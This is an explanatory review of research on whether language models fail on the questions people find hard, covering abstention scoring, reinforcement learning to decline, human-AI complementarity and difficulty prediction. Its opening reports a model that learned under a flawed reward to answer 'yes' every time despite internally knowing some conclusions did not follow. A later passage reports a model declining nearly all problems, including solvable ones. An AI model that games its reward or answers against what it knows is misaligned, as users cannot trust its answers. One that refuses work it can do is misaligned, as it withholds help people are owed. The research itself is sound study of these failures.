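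Bottman and Oblomkov give a clear example of a model not acting on information it has. They trained models to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, using a reward that gave credit for an unproved "yes". Under some versions of this reward, the models learned to answer yes every time. A probe fitted before the training could still identify from their internal activity which conclusions didn't follow. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly examined reasoning-trained models that answered unanswerable questions, and found internal signs that the questions had no answer. Its remedy uses a probe to detect those signs during reasoning and then prompts the model to decline.

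Asking a model how hard a question is gives a poor estimate of how hard people find it. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), even leading models rank questions poorly by how hard students find them, and their rankings are closer to each other than to the students' results. They also overestimate what students can do. Models are not much better at judging how hard a question is for them to answer. The models Akimitsu tested could identify the very hardest economics problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success.

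Models' errors can also follow human difficulty much more loosely than their internal activity does. Probes of Qwen3 models' internal activity reached correlations with human difficulty of 0.83 to 0.87 on the competition problems, while the correlation for most Qwen3 models' misses in the Spelling Bee puzzles was about 0.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, at 0.42. The tasks are very different, so the gap is only suggestive.

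### Why ordinary scoring rewards a guess

If training can't remove a model's errors, it might still teach the model to decline questions it would get wrong. Most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

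Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance c of being right, answering is worth on average:

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

Declining is worth 0, and the formula is positive only when c is greater than t. The table gives the value of answering at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty | 30% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
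|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of questions and its right answers from 71 to 61 percent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent and its right answers from 49 to 42 percent. Both models therefore score lower on ordinary accuracy but higher when one point is deducted for each wrong answer.

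Telling the models about the penalty wasn't enough to make them cautious. Without the two-answer check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The check runs when someone uses a model, not during training. Its threshold also depends on the model's chance of being right, which may have little to do with human difficulty. A model that applies the check correctly might decline a question any child could answer, which is safe but surprising. The check also won't stop a model from giving a wrong answer to an easy question if the model's confidence in that answer is high.

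### What models learn from a penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with such a penalty on school mathematics problems. The model got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. It was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, would give answering and declining the same average score. After 100 training steps at penalties around that value, the model behaved very differently from one penalty to the next.

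| Penalty | Accuracy at which answering pays | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more in two runs |

The highest penalty taught the model to decline nearly every problem, including all those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Training on one problem changes behaviour on others, so the model learned to decline in general instead of judging each problem. At a penalty of 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past 75 percent within 40 steps. A developer who wants a strict penalty might therefore do better to start with a mild one and raise it as the model improves.

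At the 2.9 penalty, the model declined harder problems slightly more often. It declined 11 percent of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1 percent of the rest. This was a single run, and difficulty here means difficulty for the model, not for people.

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a much stronger rise in how often a model declines as problems get harder. Their method has the model answer each question 16 times. It rewards "I don't know" if none of the answers is right and penalises declining if at least one is. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model declined 3.2 percent of the problems at the easiest of five levels in a mathematics benchmark and 31.8 percent at the hardest. The levels come from the benchmark, not from human error rates, but the result is closer to the pattern Zhou and colleagues wanted than anything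 they found in older models.

The model was still unreliable on hard questions, and 39 percent of the answers it gave across the whole benchmark were wrong. One reason may be that declining counts as a mistake if even one of 16 attempts is right. A model that gets a question right only one time in ten will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 81 percent of the time, and the reward will then discourage it from declining a question it usually gets wrong. This training is even less able to prevent rare errors on easy questions, because at least one attempt will almost always be right.

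Other attempts have gone less well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results, and training a separate program to choose which answers to show worked better. The paper describes a problem with the reward when every sampled response is an answer. The penalty for answering then lowers all the rewards equally, so it cancels out when training compares each reward with the average. As a result, a model that never declines to answer may not learn to decline.

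General progress doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found across 20 datasets that larger models were no better at declining to answer when they should. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones at declining unanswerable questions. But unanswerable questions differ from hard ones, since a word problem with a missing number can look easy even though nobody can solve it.

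### Training for the same answer in every wording

None of these experiments trained a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. Such training could reward agreement between the answers, but agreement alone would be a poor goal because it would probably favour the model's most common answer, right or wrong, as a majority vote does. If the model answered a question correctly in only three of 15 wordings, training would probably remove those three correct answers.

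Training a model to agree with itself would also make its errors harder to detect. The two-answer check that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used catches errors only when the answers differ, so a model that repeated the same wrong answer would pass. Rewarding correct answers to every wording of a question avoids this problem, but it requires knowing the right answer to each training question. Elementary tasks suit this method because a program can generate any number of sums or counting problems, reword them and check the results.

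## Whether a human-like difficulty profile is a good goal

Training for difficulty concordance would take effort that developers could spend on reducing errors overall. Whether it is worth that effort depends on whether people check the model's answers, whether they could have answered the questions themselves, and what else they know about where the model fails.

### A guide that people already have

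People already use their sense of difficulty to judge what others can do. A patient whose doctor can diagnose a rare disease assumes that the doctor can also read a thermometer. If language models were concordant, users could reason about them the same way, accepting answers to easy-looking questions and spending their time checking the rest. They wouldn't need practice to learn an arbitrary boundary between what a model gets right and what it gets wrong.

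Concordance would also prevent the overtrust that Morris and colleagues expect when users judge a model by its most impressive results. A concordant model that solved a hard problem would probably also solve easier problems of the same kind.

How hard people find a task also stays much the same when a company updates its model. The new version might start making errors at a different level of difficulty, but users would only have to relearn that level.

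Because people misjudge how hard some questions are, they would need a margin of safety. Suppose a model never fails on questions below 50 on a 100-point difficulty scale, and a user's guesses are off by at most 15 points. The user could then stop checking answers to questions they guess are below 35. The margin wouldn't help with puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, which look much easier than they are.

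### Errors that people cannot catch

One objection to concordance is that it puts a model's errors where people are least able to notice them. A user who can't solve a hard problem may be unable to tell that the model's answer is wrong, whereas most people would notice a mistake in a simple sum if they checked.

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones and makes 40 errors. People checking the answers catch 90 percent of the errors on easy questions and 30 percent of those on hard ones. The table shows how many errors remain after checking.

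| Where the errors are | People check only hard questions | People check everything |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 on hard questions | 28 | 28 |
| All 40 on easy questions | 40 | 4 |
| All on hard questions, but the model declines 30 of the 40 it would get wrong | 7 | 7 |

Concordance reduces the remaining errors from 40 to 28 for people who check only the hard questions, but raises them from 4 to 28 for people who check everything. The objection is therefore strongest when careful people review every answer, and weakest when people use the model to avoid reviewing them all.

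Declining helps in both cases, because the user doesn't have to recognise those errors. But attempts to train models to decline have had mixed results, so developers can't assume a concordant model would also be cautious.

People who know that hard questions are risky can also ask an expert, look up a second source or run the model's code. Some answers, such as a completed Sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. With concordance, people are therefore at risk of relying on wrong answers mainly when a question is hard both to answer and to check, such as an unusual medical diagnosis.

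### What a person can add to a model

A second objection is that if a person and a model have the same weaknesses, combining their answers corrects few errors. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and someone then chooses between their answers. If they fail on the same 20 questions, the chooser can get at most 80 right. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 questions, so the limit is 96.

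To reach that limit, someone has to identify the right answer every time exactly one of them is wrong. This happens on 32 questions. If q is the share of those questions on which the person choosing gets it right, the total is:

correct answers = 64 + 32q

Choosing at random between the person and the model gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, which is no better than using either alone. The table compares this case with three others in which the person and the model are also each right 80 percent of the time.

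| Where the person and the model fail | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Limit | Total if the choice is right three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 | 88 |
| Never on the same question | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Only on the 40 hardest questions, independently within them | 70 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 85 |

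In the last row, the person and the model each correctly answer all 60 easier questions and half of the harder ones. Together they get up to 6 fewer correct answers than they would if their failures were fully independent, but nobody has to check the 60 easier questions. Complementarity therefore falls less if developers aim only to remove errors on easy questions and don't try to make the remaining errors human-like.

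Experiments with image classifiers support the basic point about shared errors. *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combined people's labels and confidence ratings with the outputs of neural networks. A person and a network could do better together than two people or two networks, even if the person and the network were not equally accurate. How large the accuracy gap could be before this advantage disappeared depended on how closely the person's and the network's confidence were correlated. However, a statistical formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the network.

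When people do have to decide, the results are often worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also tended to do worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something. These averages don't isolate the effect of shared errors, but they show that a team with a high theoretical limit won't necessarily perform well.

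Dividing work by type can avoid having to judge each answer. Li and colleagues compared people with video models on eight kinds of scene, each with 150 test videos, and found that the gap in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of scene. The best model was 11.8 percentage points more accurate than people on "linking" scenes, but people were 11.8 points more accurate on rolling and sliding, and 10.5 points more accurate on dominoes. Giving each kind of scene to whichever did better on it would produce an accuracy of 77.3 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for people alone and 73.2 percent for the model alone.

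That estimate of the gain is a little optimistic because the same results were used to divide the work and to score the division. The study also didn't have people and models work together. But it shows how people can benefit when a model's weaknesses differ from their own, even if they know only what kind of scene they are looking at.

The Dutch word puzzles are a more recent example. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 88.8 percent of them, and people were right 54 percent of the time. The results for puzzles solved by none, one, two or all three people imply that a typical person could correct the model on about 3.3 percent of the puzzles. Even if someone always knew which answer to choose, the pair would reach only about 92 percent. If the model's failures had been unrelated to the person's, the limit would have been about 95 percent, so shared difficulty removed nearly half of the improvement the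 person could have made.

Morris and colleagues hypothesise that jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, because people remain valuable wherever the system is weak. A smoother system might have little effect on employment until it offered better value than people, and then replace them quickly. They also suggest that a very jagged system would be less able to carry out complex plans without human help, which could reduce the risk of people losing control of it. But a system with exceptional technical skills and little common sense could still cause accidents. They don't test any of these predictions.

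Someone who asks a model a question to avoid working out the answer has no second answer to compare, so they gain nothing from having different weaknesses from the model. They need to know whether to accept the model's answer, and how hard people find the question could help them decide.

### Why people trust a calculator

People trust a calculator because it is reliable, not because its mistakes look human. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is much harder for a person than adding 2 and 2, but a calculator does both correctly. One view is that developers should therefore make language models equally reliable and not worry about whether their few remaining errors look human.

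A calculator doesn't fail on easy sums, which is one property that concordance is meant to provide. It also has a narrow job and fairly visible limits. If a sum has too many digits for the display, the user can see that some are missing. A language model accepts almost any question and usually produces a fluent answer, so its users have no comparable sign that a question is beyond its abilities.

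The calculator example therefore supports making models reliable more than it counts against using human difficulty as a guide. As long as models make mistakes, users need some way to choose which answers to check, and an error pattern they already understand may be better than a slightly lower error rate with no pattern. But a model that made one random error in a million answers would be safer for almost every purpose than one that made 50 errors in a thousand, all on hard questions.

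### Models that outperform people on hard questions

Full concordance is a strange goal for a model that solves most of the problems people find hard. A concordant model fails above some level of difficulty, but nobody benefits from making a model fail on problems it could have solved. If that level instead rose above everything people can do, the model would fail only on problems beyond human ability.

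Human difficulty is little help in understanding those remaining errors. If everyone fails two problems, both have a human error rate of 100 percent, even if one is far harder than the other. People might still guess which looks harder, but their guesses couldn't be checked against human success rates. Concordance would then mean little at the hard end of the scale.

A guarantee on easy questions would still be useful. The model would have to answer almost everything correctly below some level of difficulty, but above that level its errors could occur on any question.

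This narrower goal also changes what people can contribute. When a model is better than people at most hard problems, many of the errors that an ordinary person can correct are slips on easy ones. Removing those slips reduces complementarity in the table's sense, but only because people no longer need to fix them. The only reason to keep easy errors would be to remind people to stay alert, and that would be harmful if people missed some of them.

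For hard questions, users would need another way to judge whether to trust the model's answer. They might rely on the model to decline to answer, on a formal proof that a computer can check, or on an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents a way to predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly, without requiring models to fail where people do. Zhou and colleagues describe each question by the abilities and knowledge it requires, then base their predictions on those descriptions.

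Eighteen scales measure what a question demands, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

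Rating questions on several scales can separate those that a single difficulty score would treat alike. In a well-known test of understanding false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This question might score 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model with strong mathematics and weak social understanding could fail it while solving a calculation that people find equally hard.

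The amount of work needs its own scale because repetition makes a task harder without making any step harder. If a model has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each of ten simple sums right, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting all ten right.

The researchers applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions and examples for each level. Five people also rated a sample. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus ratings, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

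For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a predictor on the ratings and the model's results. They measured it by AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
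|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The question's wording, turned into numbers by an older language tool | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The question's wording, read by a small language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The trained language model did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but the ratings lost less accuracy on new benchmarks. The predictors based on wording had probably learned clues specific to their training benchmarks.

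In the published study's supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. A predictor using only that rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks, slightly below the 0.74 for a predictor using only how unusual the question was, how much work it took and how hard the answer was to guess. This suggests that a single difficulty score leaves out useful information, but it isn't a test of human difficulty because a model supplied the ratings. Human error rates might predict success better or worse.

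### From abilities to a chance of success

The same scales also give each model a profile of its abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. For example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

The supplement includes a formula that compares these abilities directly with a question's demands. If the model's ability is a and the demand is d, the estimated chance of meeting that demand is:

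p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

The formula then combines the chances for all the demands. The version that best separated right from wrong answers raises each p to the power 0.25, averages the results and raises that average to the power 4. This gives low values more influence than an ordinary average would.

Suppose a question has a reasoning demand of 2 and a medical knowledge demand of 5, and the model has a reasoning ability of 5 and a medical knowledge ability of 2. The model has about a 95 percent chance of meeting the reasoning demand and about a 5 percent chance of meeting the knowledge demand. The ordinary average of these chances is 50 percent, but the formula without its extra term for guessing gives 28 percent.

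When there are many scales, one serious weakness still lowers the formula's prediction too little. If a model had a 95 percent chance of meeting each of 17 demands and a 5 percent chance of meeting the last, the formula would predict about an 85 percent chance of success. Yet a model that lacks an essential piece of medical knowledge will probably fail however well it reasons. The formula's average AUROC was 0.76, below the 0.84 of the trained predictor, which can learn that some combinations of demands matter more than others.

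### Why prediction does not yet provide a safe region

An AUROC of 0.84 shows that a predictor ranks questions well, but not that the model can be relied on to answer the highest-ranked ones correctly. For OpenAI's o1, the predictor gave 8,926 of the 16,108 questions at least a 90 percent chance of success. If o1's true success rate on that group were 95 percent, it would still have got about 450 of them wrong.

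The estimates were usually close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but not for someone who wants fewer than one error in a thousand and so needs to distinguish a success rate of 99.9 percent from one of 99 percent. However, the predictor could be more accurate than its average on the safest questions.

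Prediction was also harder for some of the stronger models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the test had too few extremely difficult questions to show where the best models fail. That shortage would be worse for newer models. They propose adding harder questions and extending the scales beyond 5, but finding safe regions would also require many more easy questions.

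Some errors would remain unpredictable even with better questions. Two wordings of the same question will usually get the same ratings, so the predictor can't identify which one will make the model fail. It also can't predict a mistake that appears in one run and disappears in the next. It could learn that such questions are risky on average, but users would still have to check individual answers.

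### What users would have to be told

Few people would want to compare 18 abilities with 18 demands before asking a question. Software could make the comparison and then give a single warning, send the question to a more suitable model or stop the model from answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest uses like these. Someone would still have to decide what chance of success is high enough, since 90 percent may be fine for a list of birthday presents but not for the dose of a medicine.

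Users who see an ability score would need to know that it isn't a safe limit. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science means it fails about half of the questions at that level. Reading the score as "reliable up to 4.3" would be the same mistake as taking METR's 50 percent time horizon for the length of task a model can do without supervision.

They would also need an accurate description of how good the predictions are. Microsoft's research blog post *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88 percent of predictions were right. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

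The warning would have to apply to the model version people are using. Training a predictor from the ratings takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, but someone first has to run the new model on the test questions and grade its answers.

A warning about a question that looks easy would perhaps be the hardest thing to explain. Users would have to trust the software over their own sense of difficulty, and they might ignore it after a few warnings about answers that turned out to be right. Zhou and colleagues compared the predictions with models' results but did not study how people respond to them. To find out whether the warnings help, researchers could give one group of users the estimates, let another rely on perceived difficulty, and count the wrong answers each group accepts.
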